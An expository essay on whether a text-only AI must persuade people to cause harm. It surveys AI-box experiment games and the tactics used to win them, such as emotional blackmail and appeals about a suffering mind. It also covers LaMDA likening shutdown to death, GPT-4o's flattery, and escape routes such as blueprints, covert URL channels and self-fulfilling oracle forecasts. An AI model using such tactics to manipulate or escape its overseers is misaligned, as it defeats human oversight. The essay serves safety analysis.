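# Whether a text-only AI system must persuade humans in order to cause harm

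## The claim and the terms it depends on

An AI system behind a text-only interface can only output text that a person reads. It has no tools or network access and controls no machinery. AI safety researchers have discussed such interfaces for more than two decades, mostly as a way to get useful answers from a very capable system without giving it the means to act. One claim from those discussions is that a system that can only write to people can cause harm only by persuading them. If that is right, measuring how persuasive a system is would also give an upper limit on the harm it could cause through such an interface.

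*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the kind of case the claim is about. A 60-year-old man had read about the bad effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He could find advice only on cutting down sodium, so he decided to try removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and read that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He came to an emergency department worried that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital. His blood held 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range.

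The physicians never saw the conversation, so what the chatbot wrote is uncertain. They think the answer probably concerned some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* gives a stronger version, in which the chatbot suggested the swap and the physicians' test question was about diet. The physicians' own report is closer to the events and leaves open whether the chatbot ever recommended eating bromide.

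The reply could not hurt anyone by itself. The man had to read it, take it to apply to food, find a seller, place an order and keep eating the compound for weeks, and he could have stopped at any point. It seems natural to generalise that if a text-only system can affect the world only through what its readers decide, it has to persuade them before it can cause harm.

### The argument in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out an early version of the claim in 2002 as a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware whose only link to the outside is a channel to its programmers. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human "would just convince you to let it out". The first speaker cannot see how it would do that "just by talking to me". They disagree about whether an AI could persuade a determined person, but both assume it would have to do so to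 get out.

A boxed AI is an AI system that its operators keep isolated from the world except for one channel to them. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it. An oracle is an AI system designed only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines the term similarly. Boxing restricts a system from outside, whatever its design, whereas an oracle is restricted by its design, so operators could also box an oracle.

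The argument behind the persuasion claim runs as follows.

1. The system's only output is text.
2. A human reads all of that text.
3. Every effect of the text on the world passes through a human decision.
4. A person who is not already inclined to a harmful act must be brought to it.
5. So the system can cause harm only by persuading a human.

Line 5 is the persuasion claim. Premise 1 describes the interface, and engineers can make it true through the system's design. Premise 2 depends on what people do with the output, which engineers control much less. Premise 3 is meant to follow from the first two because text does nothing by itself, so if it goes only to people, it can have further effects only through what they do.

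Premise 4 is about human motives and covers only people who are not already inclined to the harmful act. To reach the conclusion in line 5, the argument must also assume that the people who end up doing the harm are of this kind, and that bringing them to do it requires persuasion rather than, say, a mistake in an answer. Both assumptions are safe in Yudkowsky's dialogue, where the gatekeeper has resolved in advance to keep the AI in and knows exactly what letting it out would mean. They need a separate defence in other cases.

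The phrase "inclined to a harmful act" is also ambiguous, because the same act can be described in more than one way. The man who ate bromide was already inclined to replace his salt with something free of chloride, but not to poison himself. Because he did both in the same act, whether premise 4 applies to him depends on which description one chooses.

"Harm" also needs a narrower definition. The debate about boxed AI concerns damage that follows from what people believe or do after reading the AI's text. Insulting or frightening text can also distress a reader who makes no decision because of it, and some researchers count manipulation as a harm to its target even when it fails. The persuasion claim is best read as excluding these other harms, since otherwise a single cruel message would refute it.

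People still argue along these lines. A forum post called *levels of superpersuasion* describes extraordinarily strong persuasion as "one of few ways" an AI without a body could cause physical harm, which is weaker than claiming it is the only way. The post also offers some reassurance that great intelligence may not make up for a narrow channel, much as a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. The blog Noahpinion put a popular version of the argument more bluntly in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), writing of chatbots that "All they do is talk".

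### What counts as persuasion

Researchers do not agree on what persuasion is, and the claim changes a good deal with the definition.

In the broad sense, persuasion is any influence through communication that changes what a person believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, adopt a similar definition of persuasion as "any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour". It includes what they call rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The words "directed at" suggest an aim, but Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Their examples include Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became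 convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend this.

Burtell and Woodside's definition of persuasion is so broad that it includes simply informing someone. If a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:10, the traveller now believes something new and will probably act on it, so by this definition the chatbot has persuaded the traveller.

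Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how information alone can influence a decision. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds on this model and defines persuasion as the strategic provision of information. The model assumes that the person being advised reasons perfectly and knows how the adviser chooses what to report. Suppose a patient believes a drug has a 30% chance of working and will take it only if that chance is at least 50%. The adviser will learn whether the drug works, and has committed to a rule that the patient knows: recommend the drug whenever it works, and three times out of seven when it does not. The adviser then recommends the drug with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After a recommendation, the chance that the drug works is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, so the patient takes it. The patient takes the drug 60% of the time, although it works only 30% of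 the time, and has made no error of reasoning.

In the broad sense of "persuade", the persuasion claim means that a text-only system can cause harm only by changing what somebody believes or does. Premises 1 to 3 guarantee this without premise 4. The claim is nearly empty, because it excludes only harm that bypasses people altogether, as when a computer program acts on the text. It also offers very little comfort, because a system needs no skill to persuade in this sense; even a printed railway timetable changes what people believe and do.

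In the narrow sense, persuasion means using argument or appeal to get a person to believe or do something they were not already inclined to. Most people who find the persuasion claim reassuring probably have something like this in mind, since they picture a reader who resists. Social scientists also tend to define persuasion more strictly than Burtell and Woodside do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from other influence as intentional, non-coercive and carried out through symbols, typically language. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a "deliberate attempt to influence" beliefs, attitudes or intentions. Both definitions set a condition on the sender, whereas the narrow sense sets the condition on the reader that premise 4 needs.

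El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, note that some scholars define persuasion broadly enough to include force and threats, while others limit it to appeals to reason. Their own definition falls in between. It covers influence that a person could in theory resist, and so treats coercion as a separate category. Whether threats count as persuasion matters little for the persuasion claim, because a typed threat also has to get a reluctant reader to act, and a defender of the claim can count it as another kind of appeal.

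Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues mention two ways to do this, exploiting mental shortcuts and misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. They admit that manipulation is hard to separate from honest persuasion in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research but also shames the client about their body.

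The persuasion claim covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, and who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child is harmed even though the persuasion is honest. A system could cause harm in the same way without ever manipulating anyone.

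In the narrow sense of "persuade", line 5 is a claim about the world that could be false. It would be false if a text-only system contributed to harm through a reader who already wanted the harm, or through one who simply took its word. It is easy to switch between the narrow and broad senses without noticing. Someone who infers safety from an experiment in which a chatbot barely shifts people's opinions is relying on the narrow sense. If the same person says of a case like the bromide poisoning that the chatbot must have persuaded the man because he acted on what it wrote, they have switched to the broad sense, and the experiment is no longer evidence for their claim.

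### Routes from text to harm

There are at least six ways in which text from such a system might lead to harm, and they put pressure on different premises.

| Route | What happens | Premises it uses or denies |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system persuades a gatekeeper to let it out, and then acts without the restriction. | Uses 1 to 4 up to the moment of release, after which premise 1 no longer holds. |
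| A particular act | The system persuades a reader to do one harmful thing on its behalf. | Uses 1 to 4. |
| Help for a willing reader | Someone who already wants to do harm asks for help and gets it. | Uses 1 to 3, and denies the assumption that premise 4 covers everyone who does the harm. |
| Wrong answers taken on trust | A reader who trusts the system acts on a false or misleading answer. | Uses 1 to 3, and denies premise 4 if "brought to it" means by argument or appeal. |
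| Forecasts that change events | People respond to a prediction, and their responses alter what happens. | Uses 1 to 3, and denies premise 4, since nobody need be won over to the harmful result. |
| Text that programs act on | Software carries out what the system writes, with no person reading it first. | Denies premise 2, and premise 3 with it. |

Release and the particular act depend on how well a system can persuade reluctant people. That skill is of little use to someone who already wants to do harm. The relevant measure in that case is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. A chatbot could give large uplift without writing persuasively. If 40% of people complete a task with a search engine and 50% complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is 10 percentage points (pp).

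Wrong answers cause harm through reliance, which means acting on an answer because one asked for it and trusts the source, without having been argued into anything. OpenAI addresses this danger in the terms for its healthcare product, quoted by Live Science, by telling users not to depend "primarily or solely on the output". The man who ate bromide seems to have relied on a chatbot in this way, but without the conversation log nobody can rule out that it talked him into it.

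The border between reliance and persuasion is probably not sharp. According to one standard theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people are persuaded either by weighing the arguments or by falling back on cues such as the source's credibility. A persuasion researcher might therefore object that trusting a chatbot because it is usually right is persuasion of the second kind. The objection has some force, but there is a practical reason to keep the terms separate. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, people may resist or reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Someone who has asked a factual question and received a factual-looking answer has no such attempt to recognise.

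A self-fulfilling forecast, one whose publication helps to make it come true, is an odd case. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may cause the failure. No depositor wants the bank to fail, and each acts sensibly to protect some savings. This is persuasion in the broad sense because the forecast changed the depositors' beliefs, but no one had to talk them into wanting their money back. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate took place, lists influence through predictions among the proposed dangers of systems that only predict.

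Defenders of the claim can respond to the last route by saying that a system no longer has a text-only interface once a program carries out what the system writes. That is correct by definition, but it protects the claim by narrowing the set of systems to which the claim applies. How many real systems remain in that set is an empirical question.

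## The AI-box experiment and its nearest real cases

Writers on boxed AI have discussed the AI's release more than any other route to harm, and some have turned it into a game. At the end of Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue, the speaker who distrusts boxes offers to play the AI in a private chat and pay the other speaker $10 for not releasing it. Yudkowsky then played this game against real opponents and called it the AI-box experiment.

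### How the game works

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk by text chat for at least two hours, one playing a boxed AI and the other its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper wins by not letting the AI out. In the original version, the AI player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper holds out. The AI player may lie, plead or threaten within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the story. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may resist in any way, including by using bad logic, flatly refusing or stepping out of character.

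The AI player controls many of the facts in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that the AI has provided one. The AI player also makes up the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI. The gatekeeper doesn't have to act on any of this. A gatekeeper who answered every appeal with "no" would win, although players disagree about whether that would count as taking part in the way the rules require.

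Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained why in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list email. He argued that people who read a winning argument would say it would not have worked on them, and that people who have not seen it will find it harder to convince themselves that they are safe. In another email, he said the experiment was aimed at people who say they cannot imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would persuade them against their will.

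### The known games

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let the AI out. Before these games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards and says he had followed those for the AI player in both games.

People then began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) reports three more games, in which he won the first and lost the other two. He then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who released him in the first of these games later recalled starting out curious about his methods and intending not to care about the money. This gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win, outside the game's story.

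The LessWrong user Tuxedage played the most later games. After losing as the AI in January 2013, Tuxedage beat the gatekeeper SoundLogic in September, as described in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. SoundLogic had won every previous game as gatekeeper and put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, or 10% after hearing about earlier games. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's personality and moral views beforehand and prepared a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail. Tuxedage planned to present arguments and contradictions too quickly for SoundLogic to consider them carefully. This was manipulation as well as persuasion, because it worked by weakening SoundLogic's reasoning.

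In the comments, someone who is evidently SoundLogic wrote that after a fair bit of thought they no longer stood by the decision, and compared it to a phase that the game had induced. With a real boxed AI, such second thoughts might come too late, because an AI that needs only one irreversible act from its gatekeeper has to change the gatekeeper's mind for only a few minutes.

Tuxedage then lost two games in which the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 if they had released the AI. In one, the gatekeeper rather than the AI player decided the facts of the story. In the other, the gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier accounts and prepared deceptions of their own. Tuxedage later reported another win and an overall record of three wins and three losses. One of those wins was as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI.

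Most players kept their conversations secret, but pinkgothic (2015) published the log of a win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, with one missing stretch that the players rebuilt from memory. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. In the story, the AI complained that its confinement was like sensory deprivation, which was cruel and would eventually damage its ability to think. It then realised that its operators could repair the damage by restoring an earlier copy, and that they might already have done so many times without it knowing. It begged for an assurance that this was its first time, and Tarwedge did not give one. Tarwedge, who had not checked the clock, released it after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed deadline. The standard rules allow play to continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking. A third person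 who reviewed the log accepted the win, but worried that the agreed backstory, in which competent people had built the AI, might have made Tarwedge more trusting.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a user called Datawitch describes releasing an AI played by a housemate, Ra. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a person of roughly equal ability. The game lasted about four hours, with no money at stake, and Datawitch compared it to a marathon. Ra knew Datawitch well, which probably helped. Datawitch says a real AI might know its gatekeeper just as well if it could read the gatekeeper's old chat logs, though that would depend on what the operators let it read.

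*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* are two other accounts, both by people who played the AI and lost. Together these reports cover 15 games.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three later games | Three people | Apparently thousands of dollars | Released once, then held out twice |
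| Tuxedage, January 2013 | Leotal | Not stated | Held out |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | Not stated | Held out; the AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more on release | Released |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 more on release | Held out |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 more on release | Held out |
| Tuxedage, later | Anonymous | Not stated | Released |
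| pinkgothic, 2015 | Tarwedge | Not stated | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Two LessWrong users, one game each | Unnamed | Not stated | Held out both times |

The gatekeeper released the AI in 7 of the 15 games. The table omits some games, including SoundLogic's earlier wins, and several people say in comments that they won easily as gatekeepers and never wrote it up. One of them suggests that this biases the record, because a gatekeeper who says "no" for two hours has little to report. However, a commenter on Tuxedage's post recalled a series of games by a single AI player in which every gatekeeper but one gave in. The commenter described their memory as extremely fallible, but another reader found a mailing-list message from July 2002 that may be the source.

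### What the rules leave out

The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. Yudkowsky says it also does not count if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device (a machine that builds things at the scale of molecules) or grants an internet connection that can only request web pages, even though a real AI could obviously use either to escape. An AI with such a connection could send information out by putting it in the addresses it requests, although the connection is supposed to carry information only inwards.

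These exclusions suit the game's purpose. Yudkowsky wanted to answer people who said that they could not be talked into opening the box, and a win by trickery would not have answered them. But the game does not test the claim that a text-only system *must* persuade someone in order to cause harm. It tests whether an AI *can* persuade someone to do one particular thing. Even if every gatekeeper in the table had held out, the claim could still be false, because an AI might do harm in one of the ways that the rules exclude.

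The blueprint is the clearest example. A gatekeeper who would never open the box might still ask the AI to design a useful machine and then build it, even though nobody fully understands the design. The gatekeeper already wanted the machine, so the AI does not have to persuade them. In the terms used earlier, this is reliance rather than persuasion in the narrow sense.

*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the AI player never got out of the box. By the end, though, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had allowed the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper won under the rules, but in a real case it would hardly have mattered that the AI was still in the box.

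The rules also make the gatekeeper the only person who can release the AI, and authorize them to do so. Yudkowsky notes that if security were lax, a real AI might get out by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone". He suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, and one in which a judge decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a Trojan horse. None of the 15 games used these variants.

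### How much the games show

The games do show that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a poor guide to whether one exists. Several people were sure that no human could talk them into releasing an AI under these rules, and then a human did. Alexei, who held out against Tuxedage, drew a similar lesson from nearly losing.

It is much harder to estimate from these games how a real gatekeeper would behave. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players selected themselves. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. Tempted by the money, he dropped that policy for the three later games, although those gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. Most of the conversations are secret, so outsiders cannot rule out collusion or a gatekeeper who gave in to make a point about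 AI risk. However, Tuxedage let other players read two of the secret logs, and they confirmed that those games had followed the rules. Yudkowsky's two losses in high-stakes games are also evidence against collusion, since he would have had no reason to arrange them.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), which considers whether it would be safe to run a program sent by extraterrestrials, is less cautious than Yudkowsky. It says that "current research indicates that even well-designed boxes are useless", and cites Armstrong and colleagues. The games in the table are far too weak to support that claim. One gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out continued to advocate boxing where it makes sense.

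The imaginary stakes are probably the biggest problem. A gatekeeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will have no real consequences. Gatekeepers released the AI in one of the five games known to have involved hundreds of dollars or more, and in all four known to have involved $60 or less. The sample is tiny, and people who put up large sums may also have been more determined or better prepared, but the pattern fits the suspicion that role-play makes people easier to persuade.

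Money does not reproduce a real gatekeeper's situation either. It gives the player a reason to refuse even if they come to believe that, within the story, release would be best, and a real gatekeeper who came to believe that would have no such reason. A real gatekeeper would also have much more to lose than a player if the AI turned out to be dangerous, and much more to gain if it could in fact cure diseases.

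*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a different objection, that the gatekeepers in these games were the wrong people for the job. They had thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. Yudkowsky has talked his way out of an imaginary box more than once, but if he were in prison, it seems very unlikely that he could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. Guards rarely release prisoners, even those cleverer than they are. The post recommends that operators who want to keep an AI in look for people with simple and firm moral commitments, or people trained not to yield, such as guards or spies.

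Commenters on that post reply that the two situations differ, because a guard who frees a prisoner is almost certain to be punished, most prisoners have little to offer in return, and the prisoner has to spend the rest of their life in hiding. Another commenter answers that the gatekeeper of a real AI might be arrested too, and that the game obscures this risk because the AI player can make up a story without it. This seems right, and it makes the games look less realistic.

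Prisoners do escape. In a comment under Datawitch's post, a hospital worker recalled two security alerts about prisoners who had got away from their escorts while receiving treatment. Going by the comment, the prisoners did not persuade anyone but used an opening their escorts had left, much as an AI might use the blueprint or the web connection.

Another reply accepts the comparison with prisons but denies that it is reassuring, because a human player is a weak stand-in for a superhuman AI. As Datawitch points out, the human has only a few hours, whereas a real gatekeeper might have to resist every working day for years. Wins by human players would then be a lower limit on what a superhuman AI could do, and their losses would be little evidence of what it couldn't do. But the gatekeepers in the games were probably also easier to persuade than real ones, and nothing in the record shows which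 difference matters more. Datawitch admits that the games had little to do with their own view. They already believed that a superintelligent AI could get out, and winning would not have changed their mind.

An obvious next step would be to replace the person playing the AI with a language model, but no published study seems to have tried this against human gatekeepers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models could outdo people who were paid to persuade, which makes the experiment worth trying. But no one in that study was asked to guard a box, and people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. A gatekeeper who talks to the same system every day would have many chances to notice such unreliability.

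### Two cases with real models

Without such a study, the nearest evidence comes from two cases in which people who weren't playing a game took a real chat model's side.

The first case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. *Artificial Influence* recounts that Google had asked him to find out whether its model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with the model, he came to believe it was sentient, and he later went public. Google rejected his conclusion, placed him on leave and then dismissed him.

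LaMDA did make claims on its own behalf, at least when prompted. In the edited transcript that Lemoine published in June 2022, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. It agreed, said it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person, and compared being switched off to death. Lemoine later said that it had asked him to get it a lawyer. But the published transcript contains no request to be let out of Google's systems and no sustained attempt to persuade a sceptic. Lemoine, who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, often assumed so in his questions.

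This is close to pinkgothic's winning argument, in which the AI appealed to the gatekeeper's concern for a mind that might be suffering. Lemoine risked his job for LaMDA, so a fairly weak chat model could already lead someone to take a real personal risk on its behalf. But he had no power to release it, and the people who did were not persuaded. The game doesn't cover this situation, because one player makes the whole decision.

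The second case concerns GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from the choices in ChatGPT. Many users protested online. Some missed a tool that suited their work, and others wrote about losing a friend or companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and the company restored it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

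There is no public evidence that GPT-4o set off the protest by asking its users to campaign for it. It had, however, talked to them for months, often with warmth and flattery. OpenAI had reversed an update to the model that April because it made the flattery excessive. Most of the conversations are private, so the model may have encouraged some users to defend it, particularly those who had asked how it felt about being replaced. But the protest can be explained without this, because people who have grown fond of a product often object when a company takes it away.

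GPT-4o therefore got a kind of reprieve without, as far as anyone knows, arguing for one. It had persuaded its users in the broad sense that their conversations with it changed how they felt and what they did, but it is doubtful that it persuaded anyone in the narrow sense. The users wanted it back for their own reasons, and OpenAI gave way to its customers. An AI that many people depend on might have similar influence over its operators even if the person guarding it never read its output.

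## Designs for a question-answering AI with no motive to manipulate

The AI-box games test how well people can resist an AI that is trying to get something from them. Some researchers have instead tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by manipulating its readers.

In *Thinking inside the box*, an early study of the risks of oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) argued that the quickest way for an oracle with its own goals to gain power would be social engineering, which means getting people to do things through deception or pressure. An oracle has only words, so it would have to rely on the money and authority of the people who consult it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggest that it might, for example, feign benevolence, blackmail or bribe its operators, or give answers that subtly change the world until someone releases it.

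The 2012 paper also describes dangers that don't involve persuasion. An oracle's owners could misuse true answers. A government that asked how to crush its opponents would not need persuading to act on the reply. An oracle could also steer research by answering "undetermined". Suppose researchers ask which of ten approaches to a problem will work, and the oracle answers "undetermined" for nine of them to steer the researchers away from those. They will probably try the tenth, though the oracle has given them no argument for it. They would struggle to detect the deception because they don't know the answers themselves.

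Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore advised operators to prefer questions whose answers they can check and whose effects they can reverse. Asking for a mathematical proof is a good choice because a computer can check every step, while asking whether to release an engineered insect into the wild is a poor one because the insects may have bred before anyone learns that the answer was wrong. Choosing questions this way does little to prevent misuse, since a correct answer to a malicious question passes every check. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

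### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and can give at least one answer that would eventually lead someone to release it. Such an oracle will always give that answer. Its designers can either remove that answer from its options or make sure that giving it earns no reward.

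A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, or only from messages below a certain length. It still has a motive to manipulate people, but this restriction greatly limits its means of doing so.

The size of the list limits how much the oracle can communicate. An answer chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the information in a single yes or no. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" gives at most about 1.6 bits per answer. Twenty yes/no answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. This is still very little text, enough to spell out any four-letter string but not every five-letter one.

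Limiting the AI to short answers would rule out most of what worked in the AI-box games. Tuxedage prepared dozens of lines of attack and pinkgothic's AI player needed two and a half hours, and neither could have done much with "yes" and "no". Some experimental evidence also suggests that volume matters, since AI persuaders in 2026 lost their advantage over people when researchers held them to human writing speed. A short answer also can't contain a complicated blueprint.

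However, short answers can combine into a longer, dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If the operators can't judge either half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply part of a message that gets them both released. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking, rewarding and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second. For the same reason, an oracle must be designed to maximize only its reward for the current answer. If it also tried to maximize later rewards, it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies.

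This remedy assumes that the operators want to stay within the limit. A user who wanted a malicious program could ask for it one binary digit at a time. A program of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 yes/no questions, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

Short answers can also do harm by leaving out necessary context. If the man who ate bromide had asked a yes/no oracle whether bromide can replace chloride, "yes" would have been true for some purposes, such as cleaning. The oracle could not have added that he shouldn't put it on his food.

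One advantage of low-bandwidth oracles is that people can read an answer, act on it and judge the result themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The operators fund the project the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. No automatic system has to define success, but the oracle's reward then depends on what people do after reading its answer.

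### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published forecast can change the outcome it describes, which researchers now call performative prediction. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea through a debate among economists and sociologists that began in the 1920s. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

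The bank run mentioned earlier illustrates how this affects an oracle's incentives. Suppose the bank's depositors trust the oracle's published forecasts. If the forecast puts the chance of a run at 20% or less, nearly all of them stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If the forecast is any higher, they hurry to withdraw their money and the true chance is 98%. With no forecast, the chance is 6%, slightly higher than with a low forecast, which reassures a few people who would otherwise worry.

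The operators reward the oracle for accuracy using squared error, a standard way to score forecasts. If the oracle's forecast is p, its loss is (1 − p)² when a run happens and p² when it doesn't. If the true chance of a run is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

When the forecast matches the true chance, so that q = p, this simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected loss |
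|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 15% | 5% | 0.0575 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.2500 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

Only the forecasts of 5% and 98% are self-consistent, meaning that they still hold once people have read them. The 98% forecast has the lower expected loss, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy does better by publishing it, even though it brings on the run. The oracle needs no aim of harming the bank to do this, because the run is easier to predict than the calm. If the chance of a run after a reassuring forecast were 1% instead of 5%, a forecast of 1% would have an expected loss of only 0.0099, and the oracle would do better to publish that and keep the depositors calm.

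Shortening the answer doesn't help. Suppose the oracle can say only "run" or "no run", depositors react to these words as they would to a high or a low forecast, and the operators reward it for being right. "No run" will be right 95% of the time and "run" 98% of the time, so the reward favors saying "run", and that single bit is enough to ruin the bank. Checking the answer afterwards doesn't help either, because the check will almost always show that the oracle was right.

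This still works by influencing readers, but it is persuasion only in the broad sense. The forecast is hard to call manipulative, since it was accurate and the depositors reasoned sensibly from it. If anything was manipulative, it was the choice between two forecasts that would each have proved accurate, and the depositors never saw that choice.

The earlier objection that relying on a trusted source is a kind of persuasion also applies here, since a forecast nobody believed would do nothing. But an oracle can earn trust through a long record of accurate forecasts, even if it argues badly. Measuring how far its essays shift people's opinions would therefore reveal almost nothing about its power to start a bank run with a forecast.

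### When accuracy scoring rewards inaccurate forecasts

An oracle scored on accuracy generally won't choose a self-consistent forecast, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters who can't affect the outcome their best expected score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if no other report scores as well. Once the forecast affects the outcome, every strictly proper rule can give the best expected score to a forecast that isn't self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0% or 100%.

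The paper's own example is also a bank run, but depositors respond more smoothly to the forecast. Three forecasts are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these, 10% and 90% tie for the lowest expected loss under squared error, at 0.09. The oracle can beat both by forecasting 100%. The true chance of a run is then 94.6%, so the forecast is off by 5.4 percentage points, but its expected loss is only 0.054.

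This happens because the oracle can improve its score by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, so it will give up some accuracy for enough predictability. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post from the same group, compares the oracle to a trader who holds many securities that pay out if some event happens. The trader may buy more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the securities they already hold.

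The best-scoring forecast can differ substantially from the true probabilities. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the two was 0.10. With only two outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes this error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the reward for precision then varies enormously with the forecast, so a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

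These results describe what a scoring rule rewards, but a real system might never learn to pursue that reward. For instance, a model trained only on historical records has seen no cases in which its own forecast changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out in the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such a model might later ignore its influence or exploit it, since both behaviors would fit the training data equally well.

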